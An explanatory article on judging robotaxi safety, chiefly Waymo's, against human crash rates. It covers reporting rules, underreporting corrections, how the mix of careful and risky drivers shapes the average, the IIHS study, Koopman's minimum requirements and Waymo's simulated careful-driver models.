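# Judging self-driving car safety against average human crash rates when drivers differ in quality

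## What is being compared, and why the mix of drivers matters

An automated vehicle is a car that does all the driving itself within set limits of place and conditions. Several companies run such cars as taxis in American cities. The best documented is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Much of the public argument about these cars is over whether they are safer than people. The usual evidence is that they crash less per mile than human drivers do on average in the same places. But people do not drive equally well. The average includes commuters who have not had a claim in twenty years, as well as drunk drivers, drivers reading their phones and teenagers in their first month at the wheel. The worst drivers raise the average crash rate, so a car could beat that average and still be worse than most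 of the people around it.

The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the cars at issue are Level 4. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 2026) describes the levels on either side. A Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, needs a human who stays alert and ready to take over. At Level 3, the human may stop supervising but has to sit in the driver's seat and take over on request. Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions, does not yet exist. Crash researchers prefer to count only driverless miles, those with no human in the driver's seat, because a person there may prevent a crash that the software would have had. Waymo calls these "rider-only" miles, and they include trips with or without passengers.

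### How a crash rate is made

A crash rate is the number of vehicles in crashes of a stated kind divided by exposure, the amount of driving over which those crashes happened, normally in miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS announcement, found 64 driverless Waymo vehicles in crashes serious enough for a police report over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate for the same cities and years was 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

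Crash counts for automated vehicles come from the companies. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes under a Standing General Order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It covers any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, if the automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. It also covers crashes in which the automated car touched nothing but its braking or steering allegedly contributed to someone else's collision. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian,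 cyclist or motorcyclist. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle in the crash or struck something itself. In its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA requested approval to collect the reports for three more years.

NHTSA set up its standing general order to find safety defects, and the order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the crash counts are not adjusted for mileage, so a company with more crashes than its rival may simply drive many more miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, as Axios reported in *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, and nobody can calculate their crash rates without it. Nearly everything that follows is therefore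 about Waymo.

For human drivers, the crash count comes from police records compiled by the states, and the exposure comes from government estimates of traffic. Many crashes are missing from the police records. Drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, though the threshold varies by state, and many don't report even those crashes, often to protect their insurance premiums. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. A self-driving car company misses far fewer because it is under a federal order to report crashes and has cameras on every side of the car. Comparing the raw counts would therefore make human drivers look better than they are.

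There are two ways to correct for this. One is to raise the human crash count, as Waymo does for injury crashes. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a report for NHTSA by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo counts each recorded one as 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.47, crashes. The estimate is national, and Waymo concedes that underreporting may differ from one city to another.

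The other fix is to count only the automated crashes that a person would have reported. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates, incidents off the public road and incidents that were not really crashes. They then read the accounts of the remaining 736, from all companies, and judged that in only 22% would a reasonable person have called the police. This method takes a good deal of judgement (a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not make a crash police-reportable, while any airbag deployment did), and the researchers call it unsustainable as fleets grow. However, it does not depend on a national estimate of unreported crashes.

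### Waymo's reported rate

The rate of any-injury crashes, those in which at least one person in any vehicle or on foot is reported injured, needs the most interpretation. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 of these crashes per million miles. This is 82% lower than the benchmark, the human crash rate used for comparison, which is 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's cars had about 182 such crashes, while human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. The count includes every any-injury crash, regardless of fault.

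The correction for underreporting accounts for a small part of that gap. Without it, the benchmark would fall to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. IIHS used a different method and an earlier, smaller set of driving data, and found 81% fewer injury crashes. Its results for all police-reportable crashes varied more across cities: 76% fewer than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

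Axios quotes Waymo as saying that its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where the reported reduction is about 95%, but for crashes with any injury the factor is 5.6. The phrase "the average human driver" is a bigger problem, because no such driver appears in the data.

### The average is a blend

The data give an all-driver average, which is the number of crashes by all human drivers in an area divided by the total miles they drove. Each driver's crash rate is weighted by miles driven. The average therefore depends on the driver mix, meaning the shares of total miles driven by people with different crash risks, or in states that change the risk, such as drunkenness. If a share *s* of the miles has crash rate *r*, it contributes *s* × *r* to the average, and the average is the sum of these contributions.

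Take an invented population of two groups. Drivers who cover 90% of the miles crash 2 times per million miles. Drivers who cover the other 10% crash 20 times per million. The average is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 1.8 + 2.0 = 3.8 crashes per million miles,

which is close to Waymo's real benchmark. More than half of the crashes (2.0 out of 3.8) come from a tenth of the driving, and nobody in the population actually drives at 3.8. Now add two automated vehicles, one that crashes 3 times per million miles and one that crashes 0.67 times.

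| Compared with | Human rate | Automated vehicle at 3 | Automated vehicle at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 3.8 | 21% lower | 82% lower |
| Drivers of 90% of the miles | 2 | 50% higher | 66.5% lower |
| Drivers of 10% of the miles | 20 | 85% lower | 97% lower |

The car at 3 is safer than the average but has a crash rate 50% higher than the typical driver's. Both statements are correct, so a manufacturer could advertise the first and a plaintiff could cite the second in a lawsuit. Any car with a rate between 2 and 3.8 is likewise safer than the average but more dangerous than the typical driver. The benchmark can also change when the car doesn't. If the police got half of the risky driving off the road and careful drivers took up those miles, the average would drop to 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9, and the car at 3 would be slightly worse than average.

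The car at 0.67 has a lower crash rate than both groups, so the mix of drivers does not change the verdict for that car. The mix would have to be very uneven to change it. If the benchmark stays at 3.77 and the drivers of 90% of the miles are exactly as safe as Waymo reports its cars to be, at 0.67, those drivers contribute 0.60 to the average. The remaining 10% of miles must then contribute 3.17, which requires a rate of about 32 crashes per million miles, some 47 times that of everyone else, and 84% of all the injury crashes. This is a demanding condition, especially because careful people share the road with reckless ones. A count that ignores fault includes crashes in which somebody else ran into a careful driver, so careful drivers' own rate cannot fall very far. Crash data would have to show whether real driving is that uneven, because arithmetic cannot rule it out.

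The two crash rates often differ for reasons other than who or what was driving, which the comparison so far has ignored. Confounding is a difference between two compared groups, other than the one under study, that also affects the outcome. Location is a clear example. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 any-injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, probably because San Francisco's streets are denser, not because its drivers are worse. A fleet that drove only in Phoenix would look very safe against a San Francisco benchmark whatever its software was like. Waymo deals with this by weighting the benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most. Other differences are harder to remove. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Waymo's own researchers, lists weather,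 traffic density and time of day as known influences on crash rates that earlier studies left uncontrolled, mostly because nobody had the mileage broken down that way.

Whether the driver mix is a confounder depends on the aim of the comparison. Drunk and distracted driving are part of human driving as it is today, so removing them would distort a comparison with it. They are a confounder when the aim is to compare the software with a competent driver, because including them makes the software look better than it is.

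### Three questions in one phrase

"Safer than humans" can therefore answer at least three questions, and people who disagree about the cars are often answering different ones.

Comparing the car with the average of all drivers helps show whether it lowers today's crash toll. NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (2025) reports about 6.1 million police-recorded crashes in 2023, in which 40,901 people died and an estimated 2.4 million were injured. Drunk drivers belong in this benchmark because the toll includes their victims. Waymo considers the effect on the toll the basic question for any new vehicle technology and says its published comparison is with the "status quo". Scanlon and colleagues say this approach follows the way researchers judged airbags, seat belts and electronic stability control. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, likewise includes drunk, sleepy and inattentive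 drivers among the people he says the cars outperform. But the all-driver average measures the effect on the toll exactly only if the cars replace a representative mix of human driving. In the invented population, a car with 3 crashes per million miles prevents 17 crashes over that distance if it replaces the risky drivers and adds one if it replaces the careful ones.

*Does the car drive as well as a good driver?* Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to frame their safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Waymo applies a similar standard during development, testing its software's collision avoidance against a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It has not turned that model into a crash rate because, again, the exposure data are missing. Police may note that a driver in a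 crash was drunk, but no public source gives the number of miles people drive drunk, or sober and attentive, so crashes per mile can't be calculated for either group. Waymo also objects that such a benchmark, though valuable, would not measure any reduction in the crashes that now occur.

A passenger wants to know whether the car is safer than the particular person who would otherwise drive, and the answer can change during an evening. Someone who drives to dinner sober at 2 crashes per million miles may drive home drunk at 20. The driver mix is made up of miles, so one person can contribute both sober and drunk miles to it. A self-driving car at 3 crashes per million miles would be less safe than this person on the way there and much safer on the way back. For a passenger who would otherwise have called a cab, the comparison is with the cab driver. Waymo says that a comparison with taxis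 or human ride-hailing might be informative, but that no public source gives both the crashes and the miles of those drivers across a wide range of crash severities.

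## The case for comparing with all human drivers

Researchers who compare driverless cars with all human drivers mostly want to know whether the cars reduce the number of people hurt on the roads. Five Waymo researchers, including Scanlon and Kusano, made the fullest case for this approach in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (December 2025). They start from the 39,345 people who died on American roads in 2024, about 108 a day, and argue that this toll keeps growing while a technology that could lower it goes unused.

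Scanlon and colleagues divide the questions people ask them into two groups. Questions about the "status quo" concern the human drivers now on the road, and questions about "expectations" concern how well an automated vehicle ought to drive. The researchers accept that an automated vehicle should do at least as well as a sober driver, since society wants all human drivers to be sober. But they call benchmarks of this sort "secondary" because such benchmarks don't describe the traffic the cars are joining.

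### Earlier safety devices

Safety researchers have long measured new devices against existing crashes. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 study by Cicchino of two systems that help drivers avoid hitting the vehicle in front. Forward collision warning alerts the driver, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes. Cicchino compared cars that had these systems with the same models without them, counting how often each group rear-ended another vehicle per year of insurance. The warning alone cut these crashes by 27%, low-speed braking by 43%, and the warning and braking together by 50%. The study did not examine whether automatic braking would outperform an attentive driver.

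Scanlon and colleagues cite one estimate that airbag deployments had killed 320 people by the start of 2009, and another, from NHTSA, that frontal airbags saved 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017. Judged by total deaths, airbags are a great success, even though they killed some of the people they were meant to protect.

The analogy with driverless cars is limited. In Cicchino's study, people drove the cars in both groups, presumably with similar shares of careful and reckless drivers, so the driver mix largely cancelled out. It can't cancel out when the device replaces the driver, because only one side of the comparison has human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues point to a related difference. A driver with emergency braking is still responsible for the driving, whereas an automated vehicle takes over that responsibility, and people expect it to avoid causing conflicts. The precedent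 shows that it is normal to judge a safety device by its effect on existing crashes, but not that this is a sufficient test for a device that takes over from the driver.

### The missing mileage

There is also a practical argument for using the overall human crash rate. Waymo says it can do so because American authorities have recorded crashes and traffic for entire populations for decades. Those records do not break down mileage by the driver's condition, so a narrower benchmark has to rely on estimates.

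Scanlon and colleagues describe how Goodall estimated the crash rate of a "model driver". He took the relative risks of different driving states from studies that record people's everyday driving, and used them to scale down the overall crash rate. The result depends on how well the volunteers' relative risks apply to other drivers. An all-driver benchmark doesn't need this adjustment. Waymo also publishes a list of its crashes and its mileage by small area, so outsiders can recompute its results from public files, which is valuable when the company making the comparison also sells the rides.

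The all-driver benchmark also relies on estimates, though less than a careful-driver benchmark does. Government agencies estimate human mileage from traffic counts, and Waymo's injury benchmark uses a national estimate of unreported crashes. The benchmark that is easier to calculate is also not necessarily the right one for a given decision. If a regulator wants to know whether a car drives competently, a rough estimate of how competent people drive may be more useful than a precise average of all drivers.

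### Rules for a fair comparison

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is the closest thing the field has to agreed rules. It grew out of a two-day meeting in Washington in January 2024. Its fifteen authors came from Waymo, Cruise (then a rival robotaxi company), IIHS, the reinsurer Swiss Re, universities and elsewhere. Its fifteen recommendations cover a study's validity, transparency and interpretation. The checklist has since served as a starting point for an international standard.

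Scanlon and colleagues break each recommendation into items and mark most as "required" or "recommended". Researchers must deal with differences in how companies and human drivers report crashes, use the same units for both and account for the main sources of uncertainty. Adjusting for differences in exposure, such as the type of road or the time of day, is only "recommended". When some bias is likely to remain, researchers should test how much their choices affect the result or make choices that tend to understate the automated vehicle's safety, so that readers can treat the result as a minimum.

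The checklist tells researchers to be specific but does not say which human drivers to use as the benchmark. It gives "Is a particular ADS safer than human drivers?" (an ADS is an automated driving system) as an example of a question that is too broad, partly because it doesn't identify the benchmark population or the kind of crash. A better question, according to the checklist, is whether a driverless system has fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area. By this standard, a comparison with all drivers is acceptable as long as it is labelled as one, but "safer than humans" on its own is too vague to test.

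Four of the fifteen authors worked for Waymo, and two others, Teoh and Kidd, later wrote the IIHS study of Waymo's cars. Waymo and its most prominent outside evaluator therefore both helped write the rules. The rules mostly push researchers towards caution, so this is no reason to reject them, but the two organisations' methods are less independent than they appear.

### How Waymo makes its comparison

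Waymo starts with the crash reports it must send to NHTSA and looks for outcomes that also appear in police records. It counts a crash as any-injury if its report lists an injury to anyone involved, even one of unknown severity. It counts a crash as an airbag crash if an airbag deploys in any vehicle, and separately counts those in which its own car's airbag deploys. For serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report, because the federal form and the police grade injuries differently, and it counts crashes in which the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If it can't get the police report before publishing, it marks the crash as "unknown". There are so few serious-injury crashes that one or two missing reports could noticeably change the rate.

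Waymo then removes crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was waiting in a legal parking space. Police data also exclude human-driven vehicles in those situations. This makes the definitions match, but it also leaves out any crash in which a Waymo car brakes oddly and two other vehicles collide without touching it.

The human crash data come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates, and the mileage comes from state traffic data for the same counties. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles, not heavy trucks or buses. It also counts only crashes and miles on surface streets, because its cars have driven few miles on freeways. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would lower the human benchmark and make Waymo look worse than it should.

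After weighting the benchmark by location, Waymo applies the 32% adjustment for unreported crashes only to any-injury crashes. It doesn't adjust the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks, which count only crashes the police recorded, because nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported. If some of those crashes also go unreported, the benchmarks are too low and the comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo.

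Finally, Waymo calculates how much chance could have affected the results. A fleet with a constant underlying crash rate will still have more crashes in some years than in others. Waymo models this variation with a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, and reports 95% confidence intervals. If researchers repeated the measurement many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

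The reduction in serious-injury crashes is hard to estimate precisely because there were so few. Waymo's figures imply about 3 such crashes for its cars and 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The 95% Poisson interval around a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the data are compatible with a reduction of 85% to 99%. Waymo's cars had about 182 any-injury crashes, with an interval of 157 to 210. Compared with the 1,023 crashes expected of human drivers, that is a reduction of 79% to 85%.

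When Waymo's crash rate is compared with the human rate, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller of the two samples. It therefore matters little that Waymo's mileage is tiny next to the trillions of miles Americans drive each year, though people sometimes raise this as an objection. Waymo gives the example of an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. The difference from the human rate would have been statistically significant even if the human data had covered only 10 million miles, and beyond 100 million human miles the confidence interval hardly narrows.

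The intervals account only for chance, though. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the any-injury reduction is 74% instead of 82%, which is below the interval of 79% to 85%. At Waymo's present mileage, the method of counting human crashes affects the any-injury result more than chance does.

### Results from 7 million to 271 million miles

Waymo's researchers first made this kind of comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), when the fleet had driven 7.1 million driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later paper on the types of crashes that automated vehicles have, gives the results as 80% fewer any-injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. For the police-reported comparison, Kusano and colleagues counted every Waymo crash that the police were investigating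 and every one for which the federal report left this unknown. This probably overstated Waymo's rate, because the police don't file a report on every crash they investigate.

The 2023 paper also showed why a count of all crashes, including slight ones, is hard to interpret. In 48% of Waymo's crashes, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report bumps like these, and there is no good estimate of how many they have. Waymo now concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags.

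By the end of January 2025 the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles, enough for the same team to draw statistical conclusions about more serious crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) reports significantly lower rates of any-injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes than the human benchmarks. The team also divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in any-injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower, as were those involving a single vehicle. Waymo was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven types, although the rarer types had too few crashes to rule out a modest disadvantage.

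The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles, to the end of June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

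The airbag results are a useful check on the injury results because they involve no correction for unreported crashes, and whether an airbag deployed is less open to dispute than whether a sore neck is an injury. Both results show an 82% reduction. If the correction had created most of Waymo's advantage, the airbag reduction should have been much smaller than the injury reduction.

The advantage varies by city and type of crash, however. The reduction in any-injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Nearly half of the overall reduction comes from intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes, which now make up about half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

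Waymo combines data from every software version since driverless service began, which gives larger samples but can hide changes over time. The airbag counts suggest such a change. Waymo's cars had 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles and about 45 in the next 200 million, so the rate fell from 0.48 to roughly 0.22 per million miles. Better software is one possible explanation, but the fleet also moved into new areas during that time, and Waymo sometimes revises its methods.

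Two other studies support the overall pattern. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for automated and human-driven vehicles. This comparison requires no mileage data, so it can include companies other than Waymo. The results are consistent with the large reduction at intersections, though this method cannot show whether the overall crash rate is lower. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, still found 82% fewer any-injury crashes after matching the human benchmark to the places and hours in which Waymo's cars drove.

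### The Insurance Institute's study

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo's own staff, so the July 2026 IIHS study is important. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash records from all companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024, and narrowed them to the 736 crashes whose descriptions they judged.

The three researchers ignored the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side when they decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of them had to agree on each decision, and they discussed the cases where they differed. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. To be cautious, they counted every "maybe" as a yes.

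Of the resulting 159 crashes, 64 were driverless Waymo crashes, which were used to calculate the rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human rate of 4.06 comes from about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 0.32, with a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, so the data are compatible with a reduction of 60% to 75%.

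The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, or 7.4 per million miles, which is well above the human rate. The comparison favours Waymo only because the researchers set aside 308 of them as too minor to report. However, about 139 of those 308 decisions would have to be wrong for Waymo to match the human rate, which seems unlikely. Counting only the 25 crashes with a definite "yes" would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate.

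Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against notes about police involvement in the federal reports. Such notes appeared for 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of those marked "no". They conclude that their method may even overstate how many crashes reached the police, but the percentages suggest it may slightly understate the number. Applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the percentages imply about 83 with some police involvement, rather than 64, and a rate 59% below the human one. That is close to the 55% that Waymo's researchers found at 7.1 million miles. The calculation is rough because the percentages come from all companies' crashes, and the police may take more interest in a robotaxi than in an ordinary car.

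IIHS and Waymo closely agree on how much lower Waymo's injury crash rate is than that of human drivers, but their underlying rates are very different. IIHS puts Waymo at 0.28 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers at 1.49, both less than half of Waymo's own figures, partly because IIHS left out minor injuries that people would not have reported. The two organisations also defined the areas differently, most noticeably around San Francisco. It is reassuring that such different methods produce similar reductions. The IIHS reduction is somewhat uncertain because the level of injury was unknown in seven of the 64 Waymo crashes. If every unknown case for both Waymo and human drivers were an injury, the reduction would be about 75%.

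IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash reports, so its study tests Waymo's analysis more than Waymo's data. The study also doesn't show how the cars compare with good drivers, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. They write that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a deployment "safe", because human rates "include impaired, distracted, and aggressive drivers". The average reflects how people actually drive rather than how well a person could drive, and they consider that "both are legitimate research questions". They value the all-driver benchmark because it is straightforward to calculate and quick to update, and they add that researchers can also calculate more detailed human benchmarks.

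## The case for comparing with a sober, attentive and careful driver

Courts judge a drunk driver who hits someone against what a sober and attentive person would have done, and it is no defence that many other people drive badly. Supporters of a careful-driver standard want regulators to judge software the same way. They argue that comparing a self-driving car with the average of all drivers gives it credit for beating behaviour that the law forbids.

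People who drive for a living have to meet a higher standard still. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in a newsletter that favours driving automation, gives the example of a bus driver who hits a pupil near a school. People judge that driver much more severely than they would an ordinary motorist. Robotaxis also carry paying passengers on public roads, so the essay expresses some sympathy for holding them to the professional's standard.

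Another objection to the average is that it doesn't show who gets hurt. Total injuries can fall while one group becomes less safe.

### Koopman's argument

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he calls a lower rate of harm than human drivers "table stakes". He thinks automated vehicles should have to meet this condition and others, but he doesn't think they should have to be perfect to be allowed on the road.

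Koopman asks readers to imagine that every American car becomes automated overnight and that road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. In this scenario, all 10,000 victims are children in marked school crosswalks, hit by cars speeding through red lights. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that anyone who finds the outcome unacceptable already believes safety involves more than the number of deaths. In another example, robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrian deaths triple. Tripling the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022 would give about 22,600, still far below today's total for all road deaths. People who can't afford robotaxis would bear the extra risk.

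Koopman calls a cluster of incidents with a common feature a "risk hot spot". Companies already use this idea when they advertise that computers don't drive drunk. Software can have hot spots too, such as driving into floodwater, entering closed construction areas or failing to slow down near playgrounds. Koopman also rejects the defence that a crash was somebody else's fault. If another driver runs a red light and the automated car has time to stop but doesn't, he counts that as the automated car's failure.

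He therefore proposes a list of minimum requirements, all of which a car must meet:

- statistical harm no worse than that of comparable human-driven vehicles
- defensive driving comparable to that of a competent commercial driver
- no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users
- no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall
- compliance with road rules, except where a reasonable driver would also depart from them
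- no behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence
- conformity with the industry's safety standards
- no increase in harm across the whole transport system, for instance by drawing people away from buses and trains

A company could not make up for failing one requirement by doing very well on another. Koopman takes this approach from the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", which means setting thresholds that are good enough instead of maximising a single number.

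Some critics reject human drivers as a benchmark altogether because of the last item on the list. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport riders.

Koopman's examples show that a single total is not enough, but they don't show where the thresholds should be. He also moves between what the public will accept and what it should accept, and a frightening headline is evidence only of what it will accept. Applied strictly, his rule would keep the imaginary fleet off the road, even though that fleet would save 30,000 lives a year. Koopman replies that acceptance will start with cars that meet the other requirements but may save somewhat fewer lives, and that companies can then improve the total.

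Waymo's results so far show no shift of harm onto pedestrians or cyclists, whose injury crashes with its cars are also less frequent than the human benchmark. But such broad categories can hide particular situations in which the cars do worse than human drivers. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, and Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, says available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers in this situation, though he doesn't show the calculation. Waymo said none of these incidents involved a collision, so they don't appear in a crash rate.

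### The standard in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The wording closely follows the existing offence of careless driving, which people commit when their driving falls below what would be expected of "a competent and careful driver". Ministers' safety principles under the Act must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles, so Parliament asked for a comparison with existing traffic as well as with a good driver.

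The Act doesn't set out how to measure a careful and competent driver. UN Regulation 157 is more specific, but it covers only automated lane-keeping systems, which drive within a lane on motorway-type roads while a person stays available to take over. These systems must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide which collisions are preventable, the regulation's guidance includes a simulated attentive driver. When another vehicle cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start slowing down, then brakes at up to 0.774 g (about three-quarters of the acceleration of gravity). If the simulated driver would have avoided the crash, the system should avoid it too.

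Simulating the driver makes the legal standard testable, but the simulation uses a fixed reaction time, while real drivers' reaction times depend on how suddenly the danger develops.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo uses a simulated driver in development that deals with this problem, called NIEON (short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* defines the NIEON driver as one who is neither sleepy nor intoxicated and who looks through the windshield at the road ahead throughout the conflict, meaning a situation that will end in a collision unless somebody acts.

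The model starts from what the driver expects to happen, for example that the car in front will keep going. It measures response time from the moment events contradict that expectation. The response time depends on how quickly the situation develops, so the driver reacts faster when the car in front brakes hard than when it slows gradually. Waymo based these timings on recordings of everyday driving because laboratory volunteers usually respond to a clear signal, such as a brake light, whereas on a real road it is often unclear when the danger began. A second model then calculates how the driver brakes or swerves, and a simulation shows whether the vehicles still collide.

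*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) applied NIEON to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Waymo first released the results in 2022, so they reflect an early version of its software. In a previous study, Waymo's researchers simulated its car in the same crashes. The simulated car prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable ones without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early to let another vehicle turn left. The NIEON comparison used 16 conflicts in which another road user acted suddenly and the Waymo car had to respond. It excluded crashes in which another vehicle would have hit the Waymo car from behind.

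Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions (75%) and the NIEON driver prevented 10 (62.5%). NIEON made another five collisions less severe and failed to improve one. Waymo's software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%, so less than half as much risk remained with Waymo's software. Scanlon and colleagues also report that Waymo's software reduced the injury risk further than NIEON in every simulated event, but this is only possible in the six events where NIEON still crashed, because a prevented collision leaves no risk to reduce.

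A difference of two collisions in 16 is too small to establish much, so the injury figures are more informative. The study also can't show how much better NIEON is than real drivers, because the sample includes only conflicts that ended in a fatal crash and leaves out drivers who handled similar conflicts well.

The way the comparison works is a greater limitation. Waymo's researchers start NIEON from the position and speed that the automated car had when the conflict began. This isolates how well each driver responds to an emergency, but it excludes differences in how often they get into one. A crash rate depends on both:

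crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × share of conflicts that end in a crash.

Suppose an automated car gets into 10 conflicts per million miles and a careful person gets into 5. Using the shares from Chandler, the automated car has 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 crashes per million miles and the person has 5 × 0.375, or about 1.9. The automated car crashes a third more often even though it handles emergencies better. But if Waymo's cars get into fewer conflicts than careful people do, the NIEON comparison understates their advantage. The crashes that the simulated car prevented by slowing down early suggest they might. Researchers can't find out without the missing mileage data for careful drivers.

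NIEON is stricter than the legal idea of a careful driver because it assumes constant attention, while a careful person sometimes checks a mirror at the moment the car in front brakes. Waymo itself says that a driver who is always attentive "simply does not exist in the human population". But NIEON is more lenient in another way, because a careful person also slows down before trouble starts, and the comparison does not count that.

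### The Reference Driver

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a more ambitious model, the Reference Driver (ReD), which it developed with Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a "careful and competent human driver" and says it can also represent how such a driver anticipates danger.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how it works. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to make the world match what they expect and prefer. A driver expects and prefers to keep moving, stay in lane and not hit anything. The model repeats the following steps many times during a simulated drive:

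1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from the size of its image in the driver's eye and how fast that image grows. It ignores growth too slow for a person to notice.
2. It generates many paths that the other vehicle might take, favouring those that obey the rules of the road. Once the other vehicle breaks a rule, the model stops assuming that it will behave.
3. It adds up surprise, measured by how badly the driver's current plan is likely to turn out.
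4. When the total reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and chooses the best. It weighs speed, lane position, smoothness and safety margins, as well as the chance and severity of a collision.
5. It carries out the plan, allowing 0.2 seconds for the driver's foot to move between the pedals.

In one simulation, the driver is following 1.5 seconds behind another car at about 34 mph when the car in front brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to react, and 0.2 seconds to change pedals. The total response time of 1.4 seconds is calculated from these steps, whereas the timing in Regulation 157 is assumed.

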